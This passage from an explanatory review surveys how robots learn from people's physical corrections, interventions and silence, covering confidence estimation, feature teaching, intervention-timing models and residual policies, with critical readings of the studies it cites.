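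The person twists the cup. With β fixed at 5, the chance of a twist is about 0.0045% under A and 0.67% under B, so the robot becomes 99.3% sure that the person is worried about the laptop (B), even though its model gave the twist less than a 1% chance under either hypothesis.

Now suppose β is 0 or 5, with equal probability. At β = 0, the chance of a twist is 33.3% under both hypotheses, far higher than under either hypothesis at β = 5. After seeing a twist, the robot is 99% sure that β is 0 and only 50.5% sure of B. It has learned almost nothing about the laptop, but has good reason to suspect that its model is missing something.

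Since β multiplies the weights, a robot could double every weight, halve β and make the same predictions. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the size of the weight vector θ at 1, so that large weights cannot compensate for a low β.

How the robot should respond to a low β depends on the task. If the robot and the person are carrying something together, the researchers suggest that the robot stop and ask. If the robot is working on its own and the person occasionally intervenes, they suggest that it ignore a correction it cannot explain. A robot that plans for the average of its beliefs largely ignores such corrections without a special instruction, because an unexplained action leaves its beliefs about θ unchanged.

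### Testing it on demonstrations

Bobu and colleagues tried the full calculation on complete demonstrations, where the robot has time to run it. The robot chose among 19 settings of the weights on three features (efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop) and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided a seven-joint arm holding a cup from a shelf down to a table.

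When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every setting of the weights.

Two other tests went less well. In the first, the person was in a different position, so some paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop. From those paths the robot concluded, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. In the second test, people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, a feature the robot had. The designers had defined it as the sum of the distances to the table along the whole path, so the best path drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as one would with coffee, so a single demonstration no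 longer clearly indicated one setting of the weights. From all twelve demonstrations, however, the robot identified the right feature.

### Estimating confidence during a push

Weighing every combination of θ and β is too slow for a correction in progress. Bobu and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only the push and the change in features it caused. The robot searches for the smallest push that would have changed the features by the same amount, and estimates

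β = k ÷ (2λ × (|actual push|² − |smallest push|²)),

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push (seven for a seven-joint arm) and λ is the penalty for effort from the reward function.

The idea is that people don't waste effort. If someone presses straight down and the cup goes down, the push was an efficient way to lower it, so lowering it was probably the aim. If someone twists the cup and it drops slightly, a much gentler push would have produced the same drop, so the drop was probably a side effect. For a push with a strength of 10, the difference between the squares of the actual strength and the strength needed is 19 if 9 would have been enough, and 91 if 3 would have been enough. The estimate of β is about a fifth as large in the second case.

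To make a decision from this estimate, the robot needs typical values to compare it with. The researchers recruited another 12 people, told them which feature to correct, and recorded their pushes. They then calculated β with that feature in the robot's list and without it. The values were significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, which is why a robot that learns from every push makes mistakes.

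The robot uses these recordings to estimate the probability that its features explain a new push, and it scales the basic update roughly by that probability. If the probability is 1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2, as before, but if it is 0.1, the weight rises by only about 0.02. People often change several features at once, so the robot makes a separate estimate for each feature.

This method allows the robot to learn nothing from a push. The one-at-a-time rule always updates the feature that changed most, even when the person was correcting something the robot has no feature for.

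Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. For each mistake, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Each person worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that kept β fixed and learned from every push.

When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β followed a path closer to the desired one (p = 0.001), and its weights wandered less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly (p = 0.9991 and p = 0.16). The researchers take this to mean that estimating β does no harm when the model is right, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a small harm. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not think the robot completed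 the task better or understood them better. This is as one would expect, since the robot only avoided learning the wrong thing and still had no way to learn the right one.

### Where low or high confidence misleads

The laptop mix-up is an example of what Bobu and colleagues call perhaps the biggest limitation of their method: a robot may find a wrong hypothesis that fits well enough and treat the rest as noise. Adding features makes misspecification rarer but also harder to notice, because a robot with hundreds of features will nearly always find some combination that accounts for one push, whether or not it is the right one. Ruling out every wrong combination requires many varied corrections, but people have little reason to supply them, since they push a robot because they want it to stop doing something.

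The gradual lowering of the cup shows the opposite error. The robot had the right feature, but people did not behave as the Boltzmann model and the designers' formula predicted, so their demonstrations looked like noise. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a bad model of the person. The robot should ask to be taught a feature if one is missing, but if its model of people is wrong, a new feature won't help and the request will waste the person's time.

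The method also needs calibration with sample pushes for which the researchers already know the person's aim, and they had no automatic way to set it up for a new task.

### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that can't explain a push could ask for full demonstrations and try to learn a new reward function from them. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) argue that this asks the person to teach too much at once, because a demonstration mixes what matters with how much it matters. They have the person teach the missing feature by itself before the robot returns to the push.

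The person does this with feature traces. To teach "over the laptop", they place the robot's hand directly above the laptop and guide it away until the distance feels right, then repeat this in other directions and from other heights. They don't have to give any numbers. The robot assumes only that the feature is strong at the start of each trace, weak at the end, and falling in between.

That assumption produces a lot of data from little work. Any two points on a trace form a comparison, in which the earlier point should have the higher value. The traces in the experiments averaged 39 points, which gives 741 comparisons each and more than 7,000 from ten traces. A small neural network learns to give each arrangement of arm and objects a value φ between 0 and 1, using the same kind of probability model as before:

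P(point 1 has more of the feature than point 2) = exp(φ₁) ÷ (exp(φ₁) + exp(φ₂)).

The model allows for some comparisons being reversed, because people's hands wobble. Further comparisons train the network to give similar values to all the starting points, and similar values to all the end points.

After the person pushes the arm, the robot estimates β. If β is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual. If β is below the threshold, the robot asks for traces, trains the network and adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the original push and applies the one-at-a-time update, which now changes the new feature's weight. Finally, it plans a new path.

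The researchers first supplied the traces themselves, using a real arm and six features. They checked each learned feature at 10,000 positions, many far from any trace. Most learned features closely resembled the true ones. The hardest, which penalised passing between two objects as well as hitting them, had the right general shape but lacked the detail.

They then compared the method with a neural network that learned a reward function from full demonstrations. In each of three tasks, one feature was missing. Learning the feature first gave a more accurate reward function at every amount of data they tried (p < 0.0001) and better paths (p = 0.0001), even though the demonstrations contained more data points. The comparison stopped at ten traces or ten demonstrations. The researchers note that learning from demonstrations might catch up with more of them, but that would mean more work for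 the person.

The researchers also helped the robot by choosing the network's inputs for each feature. The network did badly when it received both the positions and the orientation of the hand, because it learned accidental patterns linking the two. The researchers therefore gave it only positions for features such as distance to the laptop, and only orientation for keeping the cup upright. A robot faced with an unexplained push would not have the information to choose between these inputs in advance.

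Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the study with people other than the researchers took place in a simulator, where 12 participants with technical backgrounds dragged a virtual arm with a mouse cursor. After a practice round in which they could see what the robot had learned, each gave ten traces for each of three features. The features learned from these traces were much closer in quality to the researchers' than to an untrained network, and the difference from the researchers' was not statistically significant (p = 0.096). Reward functions built on these features were still more accurate than those learned from the researchers' demonstrations on the real arm, although the researchers supplied the corrections that set the weights.

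Bobu and colleagues told participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether someone who has just pushed a robot out of annoyance can work out what was bothering them. The researchers also doubt that people could teach something as abstract as comfort this way, and they expect difficulty with strict limits, where a feature switches on at a boundary instead of fading gradually.

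*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. People teach each feature separately and then show the robot how to combine them. This approach beat learning everything from demonstrations in most cases, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in the simulator. Errors in several badly taught features can add up, whereas a robot missing only one feature can still rely on the rest.

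### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

As described earlier, traces that move the arm could not show whether the robot should avoid a laptop or the cup beside it. Ngui and colleagues therefore have the arm repeat the same movement while the person rearranges the scene until the movement becomes acceptable. Because the arm's path, speed and posture stay the same, none of them can explain why the person made the change.

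Some preferences can't be expressed by moving the arm. If a person wants a cup on the table kept away from the laptop, pushing the robot moves neither the cup nor the laptop. Editing the scene by moving the laptop away from the arm still leaves some ambiguity, because it also changes the laptop's distance from the other objects. The edit is more reliable for identifying which object matters than why it matters.

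Ngui and colleagues designed their system for extended reality, in which the user handles a virtual robot and virtual objects. This removes a practical problem with feature traces, which require the user to put the robot in situations it should avoid, such as holding a full cup over a laptop. The user can also make changes that would be awkward on a real table, such as swapping a full cup for an empty one.

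The network from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* could not learn properly from such edits because it received too little information about the scene. The researchers therefore built two replacements. The relational model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, along with properties such as "fragile" or "open". Moving the laptop 20 centimetres to the left therefore gives the model the same input as moving the hand 20 centimetres to the right, so the model can learn from either kind of correction. The graph model also includes the objects' positions relative to one another and learns which of these relations matter.

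In the simplest test, the robot had to learn to avoid the space above a laptop. All the models learned this from traces in which the arm moved, although one version of the graph model needed more data. When the laptop moved instead, only the relational model learned roughly the same feature. The graph models marked far too large an area as forbidden, and made the same mistake in the scene with the cup next to the laptop.

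The graph models did better when the preference depended on what the robot was carrying. Here the robot had to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. The researchers supplied traces for the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces for the closed one, where every point should have the same value. The graph models came close to zero error for the closed cup. The older network had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned to avoid the laptop in both cases.

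Neither model was best in all three tests, so a designer would have to guess in advance what kind of preference people will want to teach. The edits also show only what the person cares about. To set the weight, the robot would need to know how much inconvenience the person would accept to keep the cup away from the laptop. Ngui and colleagues propose measuring this by asking people to move an object just far enough to make the robot's motion acceptable, but they have not yet tested this.

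## What does the timing of a correction reveal, and what does silence mean?

The learning rules described so far use only the moments when someone is pushing the robot's arm. Without a push, the intended path is the same as the planned one, so the weights don't change. But people choose when to push, and they don't push for most of a task.

In the two-hypothesis example from the coffee scene, the chance of a push was 27% if the person did not care about height and 73% if they disliked a high cup. Doing nothing is therefore more likely from someone who doesn't care, so a single moment without a push would lower the robot's belief that height matters from 50% to 27%. If the robot treated five such moments as independent evidence, its belief would fall below 1%.

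This assumes that the person was watching. Suppose they look up from the laptop only a fifth of the time and never push while looking down. The chance of a push drops to about 5% or 15%, depending on whether they care about height, and one moment of silence lowers the robot's belief only to 47%. (Silence here means not stepping in, whether or not the person is talking.)

### Reading silence as approval

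In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trained a one-tenth-scale car that a person could take over at any time. They assume that the person considers some range of driving "good enough", lets the car drive while it stays within that range, and takes over as soon as it leaves.

This assumption lets the researchers label a whole recording. The last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, count as bad, and everything earlier counts as good enough. The person's own driving is an example to imitate. The car learns a cost for each action in each situation. Good moments should have a cost below a threshold and bad moments a cost above it, and the person's actions should have a lower cost than the alternatives. If the threshold is 0, training lowers the cost of a good moment from 0.3 but doesn't change a cost that is already −0.3.

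A car that learns only from takeovers may become good at recovering from a skid without learning to avoid one. Spencer and colleagues compared such a car with one that also learned from its human supervisor's silence, testing both on a right turn. The takeover-only car stopped hitting walls after 223 samples of human driving, while the other needed 311. But the takeover-only car kept weaving, and its steering was about 60% jerkier after the same number of training rounds.

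The researchers told the supervisor to intervene as consistently as possible, and tried other styles in simulation. An overeager supervisor did more work and kept the car from making mistakes it could have learned from, while a passive one gave it too little to learn from. When a simulated supervisor scored similar-looking scenes inconsistently, the car stopped improving early. One reviewer of the 2020 conference paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues expected the central assumption to fail with real people, because they are inconsistent and their idea of good enough changes over time, and added that nobody can pay attention constantly.

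### What stepping in costs

A person may also stay silent because stepping in is not worth the trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, ask whether you would stop a robot that is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, and whether you would do so if the jar were plastic. Their model of the decision is

probability of stepping in = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c).

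Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts a number into a probability. It gives 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. The threshold c represents the effort of stepping in. Suppose stepping in would improve the outcome by 3 points for the glass jar and by 0.5 for the plastic one.

| Chance of stepping in | Easy to reach the robot (c = 1) | Hard to reach the robot (c = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Glass jar | 98% | 50% |
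| Plastic jar | 31% | Under 1% |

If the robot is easy to reach, silence near a glass jar is strong evidence that the person expects no accident. If the robot is hard to reach, silence is much weaker evidence, because the person would let it carry on half the time even when they expected it to break the jar.

The formula uses the *expected* value of the robot's action because the person has to decide before seeing what the robot does next. Whether the person stays silent therefore depends on both what they want and what they think the robot will do. Both are unknown, so Korkmaz and Bıyık train one neural network to represent the person's preferred actions and another to represent the person's predictions of the robot's actions. They train both networks on the silent moments as well as the takeovers.

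In simulated tasks, this method matched or outperformed its competitors with the same number of takeovers. But the simulated people decided when to step in using the method's own formula, which gave it an advantage. In a test with a real arm and a real supervisor, the robot learned to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each.

Ten people then supervised the same task, taking over with a game controller about 30–40% of the time. The formula predicted their takeovers better than either assuming that nobody would step in or using a neural network trained on earlier rounds. But it uses only the current moment, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge assuming that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately, though their participants had watched it make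 only three attempts before they started.

### Sixty people and a robot that never learned

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three assumptions behind such methods: that people correct a robot only when it clearly departs from its goal, can tell when a correction is needed, and trade effort against precision.

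Sixty people each supervised a seven-joint arm for 64 trials. Its task was to place coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and people could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time. The researchers programmed the robot to succeed in 25% of trials for half of the participants and in 75% for the other half. In half of the planned failures, the robot headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it missed all the holes.

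The robot also moved in one of three ways. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated its direction so that an onlooker could tell early where the arm was going. Illegible motion started towards holes that were not the robot's target. Ten people saw each combination of success rate and motion.

The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the robot followed preset paths, and everyone received the full bonus and an explanation afterwards. The story gave people a reason to correct the robot carefully. But participants with the poor robot saw it make as many mistakes late in the session as at the start, despite dozens of corrections, and some may have concluded that correcting it early was pointless.

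When the motion was legible or predictable, people stepped in earlier with the good robot than with the poor one. With legible motion, an average of 16% of the planned path remained when people corrected the good robot, compared with 4% for the poor one. Wang and colleagues had expected people to trust the good robot and let it go further. They suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Their analysis treats about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, which they acknowledge may overstate the statistical strength of this result.

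The formula in *MILE* does not easily explain this finding. Under the formula, someone who expects little of a robot should gain more by stepping in, and so should do it sooner. To fit the data, c would have to be higher for the poor robot. That is possible, since people who must correct three trials out of four may save effort by waiting until they are sure, but a single fixed c could not represent this difference.

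### Did people let the poor robot fail?

The second assumption was that people know when to correct. Wang and colleagues report that people left 11.3% of the poor robot's failures uncorrected, compared with 2.8% of the good robot's. People also needlessly corrected the good robot in 9.8% of the trials in which it would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the poor robot. Both results contradict the researchers' predictions.

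These figures don't fit the design of the experiment. Each person with the poor robot saw 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. If they missed 11.3% of the failures, they left about 5.4 uncorrected, along with nearly 16 successes. About a quarter of the uncorrected trials should then have been failures, but the paper reports 4.1%. The numbers do fit if the two measures were swapped.

| | Poor robot | Good robot |
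|---|---|---|
| Failures that people let pass, as reported | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Share of uncorrected trials that were failures, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| That share, calculated from the first row | About 26% | About 1% |
| That share, calculated after swapping the first two rows | About 11% | About 2.5% |

The number of corrections also fits the swapped rates better. The paper reports 1,411 corrections of the poor robot, while the swapped rates imply about 1,390 and the reported rates about 1,290.

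If the measures were swapped, people missed slightly *more* of the good robot's failures (7.1% against 4.1%), as the researchers had originally predicted, but that difference disappears when the first eight trials are left out. The finding on needless corrections also becomes doubtful, because the swapped rates and the tallies of corrections together suggest that people needlessly corrected about 6% of successes with either robot.

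Wang and colleagues recommend that learning systems trust silence less when a capable robot is at work. On the swapped figures, silence was the more reliable sign of success with the capable robot, so this advice would change too.

On the third assumption, precision increased with effort, but only slightly. The researchers measured effort by the torque people applied during a correction, and precision by how close the robot's hand ended up to the right position and angle. The rank correlation between the two would be 1 if more effort always meant more precision. It was positive in all six groups but ranged only from 0.01 to 0.18, so how hard someone pushes is a poor guide to how precisely they have placed the arm.

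### Inferring the goal from the moment of contact

If people step in when a robot's motion starts to look wrong, the timing of their correction gives some evidence about what would have looked right. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tried to use this timing in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*. They analysed recordings of 120 people doing the same supervision task, twice as many as the earlier paper reports on.

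Their first step was to predict when people would step in. At each moment, they described the robot's motion with seven features:

- how closely its direction matches a smooth path to the goal
- how far it is from where such a path would take it next
- how directly it is heading for the goal
- how steady its direction is
- how clearly the motion reveals the goal
- how far away the goal is
- how efficient the route is so far.

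A neural network took these features over time as input and estimated, for each moment, the chance that the person would have stepped in by then. It predicted corrections better than a network that used only efficiency, the feature that corresponds to the usual Boltzmann model. No single feature was decisive, and removing the distance to the goal even improved most of the predictions. This suggests that people pay more attention to how the robot is moving than to how far it still has to go.

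The robot can then infer the goal from the time of a correction. Suppose it is heading for the blue hole and the person takes hold of it halfway. The network might give a 12% chance of a correction at that moment if red is the right hole, and 2% if blue is. The robot combines this with the position of its hand and the direction in which the person first moves it, with a weight of 0.8 for timing and 0.2 for position and direction. If position and direction fit both holes equally well, the odds in favour of red are (12 ÷ 2)^0.8, or about 4 to 1. The robot therefore gives red a probability of 81% before the person has finished moving the arm.

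For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the robot's motion, adding their timing to their position and direction gave a better early estimate of the goal. When corrections from the end of the motion were included too, adding timing made the early estimate worse. Timing added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the right hole. Timing can therefore help a robot guess early which hole someone has in mind, but in this task it didn't help the robot learn more exactly where a shape has to go.

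Most corrections also came late. Of roughly 3,600 corrections in the recordings, Wang later found only 876 that came in the first 90% of the planned motion and were suitable for a follow-up study. So about three-quarters of the time, the robot had almost finished before the person corrected it.

### Turning a correction into comparisons

The follow-up study uses those 876 corrections. It treats each correction as better than what it replaced. It also compares the moments before the person stepped in, assuming that people intervene because the robot's behaviour has been getting worse.

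Suppose the arm is carrying a red block and the person takes hold of it at the fourth moment of the recording. The silence before the correction gives three comparisons: the first moment was better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the fourth. Wang gets more comparisons from the correction by dividing both the person's path and the robot's planned path into 30 matching points and counting each point on the person's path as better than its counterpart. A neural network then learns to score the robot's behaviour so that the better side of each comparison tends to score higher.

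In the first of two tests, Wang used the scores to infer the intended hole from a correction. In the runs used to choose the settings, the mismatch between the inferred and true goals, where zero is perfect, averaged 0.07 for comparisons made after the person stepped in and 0.16 for those made before. Comparing the two paths as wholes instead of point by point gave a mismatch of 0.70.

The second test was to predict how soon the person would step in. The run-up was more useful for this, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the point-by-point comparisons. A model that combined the two did about as well on each test as the better one alone. It also did about as well with people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

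When Wang shuffled the order of the scores, the combined model's forecasts got worse. This is direct evidence that the way a motion develops helps predict when someone will step in, and a formula based only on the current moment cannot capture that effect.

Both tests use stand-ins for what people value, which nobody can observe directly. The models also had information a working robot would lack: the true goals, both during training and when forecasting. Every recording in the study contained a correction, so the forecasts cover *when* a person will step in but not *whether* they will. Neither 2026 study changed any robot's behaviour, so neither shows that using timing would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

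### When silence is evidence

The three methods interpret the same silence differently.

| | Silence long before the person steps in | Silence just before |
|---|---|---|
| Spencer and colleagues | The behaviour was good enough | The behaviour was already bad |
| Korkmaz and Bıyık | Stepping in did not seem worth the effort | The same |
| Wang | The behaviour was better than what followed | The behaviour was worse than what came before |

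The last few moments before a correction are the hardest to interpret. The person may have approved until they intervened, noticed the problem late, or noticed it at once and waited to see if the robot would recover. A robot that counts those moments as approval risks learning the mistake the person was about to correct.

A whole task without a correction is better evidence, but its strength depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose people let 5% of failures pass uncorrected and never correct a success. If the robot fails in 75% of trials, about 13% of its uncorrected trials will be failures. If it fails in 25%, the share is 1.6%, even though people are paying the same attention. Silence is therefore least reliable early in training, when the robot fails most often.

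Even from an attentive person, silence means at most that the robot's behaviour was tolerable given the effort of changing it, not that the person liked the route or would have chosen it. In the coffee scene, someone who lets the cup pass over the laptop may be content or may have their hands full. The robot could give silence more weight when the person is looking at the arm and has a free hand within reach of it, but none of these experiments measured where people were looking. Their participants also had only to supervise. A person with work of their own has more reasons to leave a robot alone, and may pause for reasons unrelated to the robot.

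## How do corrections teach a robot run by a neural network?

In the coffee scene, the robot scored possible paths with a list of weighted features and followed the best one. Many current robots have no such list and instead choose each action with a policy, a neural network that researchers trained on demonstrations. The network takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next few movements. It may have learned to keep cups low, but it has no weight on height that a push could change.

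Researchers can also train the network to copy a correction, treat it as evidence that the corrected path is better than similar paths, or use it to decide where the robot should experiment.

The oldest method is to copy demonstrations. A policy that only imitates tends to make more mistakes after its first, because it reaches situations the demonstrator never showed. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a policy with an error rate of ε on the demonstrator's own route may make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the half-trained policy act, has an expert supply the right action for each situation it reaches, and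 retrains on everything collected so far. But people find it hard to give good actions when the machine doesn't respond to them. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person decide when to take over, and records their actions only while they have full control. In simulated driving, its policy learned faster and more steadily than DAgger's.

### Pushing while the policy keeps running

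Taking over works less well when the robot is pressing on something. If an arm is holding a book against a shelf and a person abruptly takes control without pushing equally hard, the force jumps. The person also can't feel what the policy was about to do. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) puts a handle on the end of the arm and leaves the policy running while the person pushes. A steady push of 10 newtons moves the arm about one centimetre off the policy's path. A key on the handle records when each correction starts and ends.

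Xu and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and train a small second network to produce a residual, an adjustment that the robot adds to the original action. This network also receives readings from a force sensor, and it outputs both a change in position and the force the robot should sense. Copying only the arm's position would not work, because the position was partly the result of the person's push.

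The researchers tested this on two tasks, standing up books that lay flat on a shelf and fitting a thin belt around two pulleys. The original network had learned from 150 demonstrations per task, and the researchers added 50 episodes with corrections. Over 20 trials, success rose from 40% to 100% with the books and from 20% to 70% with the belt. When the corrections came from full takeovers instead, the same kind of network's success rate was 45 percentage points lower with the books and 30 points lower with the belt. Training the original network further on the corrections alone made it perform worse than before.

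The belt result depends heavily on one design choice. Xu and colleagues tried the second network with and without the original network's action as an input, and reported whichever version did better on each task. The version with this input succeeded in 100% of trials with the books but only 25% with the belt, which was almost no improvement. The version without it succeeded in 75% of trials with the books and 70% with the belt.

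*PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) compared correcting a robot arm by hand with correcting it through a SpaceMouse, a small handheld controller. One operator used both methods on a Franka arm while it learned four insertion tasks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. With the same control software, guiding the arm by hand reduced the total amount of intervention by 34–64%, and the two methods' final success rates differed by no more than one percentage point. However, the operator knew which method was in use, and the researchers repeated only one of the four tasks, where the reduction was 36%. The arm also could not distinguish the operator's push from the part pressing against its socket.

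A physical correction can also be limited to selected fingers of a robot hand. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) worked with a five-fingered hand that had learned in simulation to flip objects but misjudged real contacts. The operator loosened selected fingers and moved them by hand while the policy controlled the rest. A new policy trained on the corrected runs flipped objects in 43 of 50 trials, compared with 7 of 50 for the original policy. For one object, guiding the thumb took the operator 2.4 minutes, while guiding the full motion took 13.2 minutes, not counting failed attempts in either case.

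### Better than the paths around it

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains a neural network to score motions. Training requires only that what the person did scores higher than the alternatives, whereas copying treats the correction as the right answer. The network serves as the reward function and needs no list of features. It takes the positions of the robot and the objects and returns a number from −1 to 1, and a path's score is the sum of these numbers over its points.

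Each correction supplies two kinds of comparison. The corrected stretch of motion should score higher than the stretch it replaced, and higher than random, smooth distortions of itself, which a computer can generate in any number. The probability that the correction is better follows the same formula as for feature traces, with the scores of the two stretches in place of the feature values. If the network scores the correction 1.2 and the original stretch 0.8, the probability is 60%, and training adjusts the network to raise it. Likewise, a full demonstration should score higher than distortions of itself, and when a person ranks two motions, the preferred one should score higher than the other. Because all three kinds of feedback become comparisons, one network can learn from them together. The robot then computes the highest-scoring path directly, without practising by trial and error next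 to a person.

Wang's comparisons, described in the previous section, assume only that a correction is better than the motion it replaced. Training on the distortions requires the strong assumption that it is also better than nearby motions, including those that go further in the same direction. Someone who can't reach the far side of a table will stop the arm short, and the network will learn that stopping short is best. Mehta and Losey acknowledge the problem and suggest that rankings could expose it, because people can judge motions they can't perform.

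Fifteen people taught a Franka robot arm three tasks, with five people on each task. They used four learning methods and gave six pieces of feedback for each method. The unified method came significantly closer to the intended motion than two of the other methods on every task, but it beat the third, plain imitation, on only one. The other methods received different feedback from the unified method (all demonstrations, or demonstrations and rankings), so some of the advantage may come from the mix of feedback rather than from how the network learned.

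In simulation, Mehta and Losey also compared their network with methods that use features, including *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, where people teach a missing feature by guiding the arm. When the robot had every relevant feature, the network did about as well or worse. It usually did better when one feature was missing, and always did better when all of them were missing.

### Using corrections to decide where to practise

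Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) doubt that a robot should aim to reproduce corrections at all. In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, they argue that a person responds to the situation at that moment, and an adjustment that looks sensible may still knock something over soon afterwards. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), uses corrections to narrow down when and how the robot experiments, but the outcome of the task determines what the robot finally does.

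They used the right arm of a Miroki humanoid robot for three tasks: stacking trays, putting a marker into a narrow groove and stacking cups in a holder. The existing policy, trained on about 55 demonstrations per task, reached the right place but often failed at the final placement. During 8 to 10 runs per task, a person added small adjustments with a SpaceMouse. The person did not touch the arm, so these were not physical corrections, although pushing on a handle would produce the same kind of data. The robot's action becomes

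action = original action + g × r,

where r is the residual and g is a gate, either 0 or 1. While the gate is closed, the robot behaves exactly as it did before.

*FAWAM* (2026), a system for tasks that depend on contact force, trains its gate by labeling the moments when the person was correcting as 1. By then the person has already moved the arm, and a robot working alone may never get into that position. Singh and colleagues left those moments out and used the five timesteps before each correction, when the robot was still in control. When they ran the original policy ten times without a person, the gate trained on these earlier timesteps opened in every run, while a gate trained on the corrections never opened.

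A gate that opens in every run may still open at the wrong times. On recordings held back from training, the marker gate caught 17 of 36 corrections. It was selective, though, and was open for only 8.5% of the time when the robot practised with the marker. Singh and colleagues also warn that the gate may depend on the operator, since people differ in when they step in.

Xu and colleagues found that the robot succeeded less often when they sampled these same moments, the run-up to each correction, more heavily in their own training. The two results are compatible because the robot's situation just before a correction is a good sign that it needs help, even though its action at that point is a poor example to copy.

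Once the gate opens, the residual can move seven joints in any combination. People's corrections use few of these combinations because lowering a hand, for instance, bends the shoulder and elbow together. If the shoulder always turned twice as far as the elbow, one number would describe the whole correction. Singh and colleagues calculated the main directions in which people had moved the joints. Three directions accounted for 97.3% of the squared size of the corrections with the trays, while two accounted for 96.0% with the marker and 97.7% with the cups. The robot experimented only along these directions.

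The robot then practised alone. In each run it chose one direction, forwards or backwards, and added the same small nudge that way whenever the gate was open. A reinforcement learning algorithm used the task reward, but not the human corrections, to learn which adjustments led to success. After two rounds of practice, the researchers compared ARC with the original policy and with a network that used the same gate but copied the human corrections.

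| Successes in 12 trials | Original policy | Copying the corrections | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Marker in groove | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| All three tasks | 33% | 31% | 75% |

The overall improvement is large, but 12 trials are too few to measure it precisely on a single task. With the marker, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 9% to 53% for the original policy and 32% to 81% for ARC.

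The comparison also doesn't prove that copying was the problem, because the copying network could move all seven joints freely and had no practice runs to learn from. Singh and colleagues trained another copying network that used only the main directions, but they reported no success rate for it. Its adjustments were typically almost four times as large as ARC's, and along the most important direction the two networks agreed on which way to move only 38% of the time. But this copying network had barely learned to copy, since training reduced its error in predicting new corrections only from 1.98 to 1.90 degrees. Xu and colleagues copied corrections successfully, with about five times as many correction episodes and with force readings as well. Copying may need more corrections than guiding practice does.

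Some systems combine copying with practice. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct each action and how consistent those corrections would be. It keeps the robot close to the corrections where they are consistent and gives it more freedom where they vary.

### What is lost without features

The tasks that Xu, Singh and their colleagues chose have results that anyone can check, such as whether the belt is on the pulleys. In the coffee scene, the cup may arrive safely by either route, but the person cares how it travels, and a reward for safe arrival would not capture that preference. ARC tries both ways along each direction, so if a person nudged a cup left to keep it away from a phone, but cups landed better from the right, the robot would learn to move right.

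A network that copies corrections might keep to the left, but nobody could tell why by looking at its parameters. By contrast, the robot in the earlier example had a weight of 0.5 on closeness to the table after one push. An engineer could look up that number, or the robot could display it, and the person could reply that they had only been worried about the laptop. Xu and colleagues' second network has about two megabytes of trained parameters, none of them labeled as relating to height or laptops.

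The robot also loses a way to notice that it has misunderstood, because situational confidence depends on hypotheses about what the person wants, and a network that only copies people has none. Kelly and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They trained several networks on the same driving data and measured how much the networks disagreed when people took over. High disagreement suggests that the policy is in a situation unlike those it was trained on, but it doesn't show what the person wanted.

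Readable weights can be wrong when the robot lacks the feature that the person was correcting. In those cases, Mehta and Losey's unreadable network usually did better. An engineer can also partly inspect their network by giving it any two paths and seeing which scores higher, but can't tell from the scores why it ranks higher. To find out whether the network favours low cups or avoids laptops, the engineer would have to move the laptop and score the paths again.

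## How does a robot estimate effort and fatigue?

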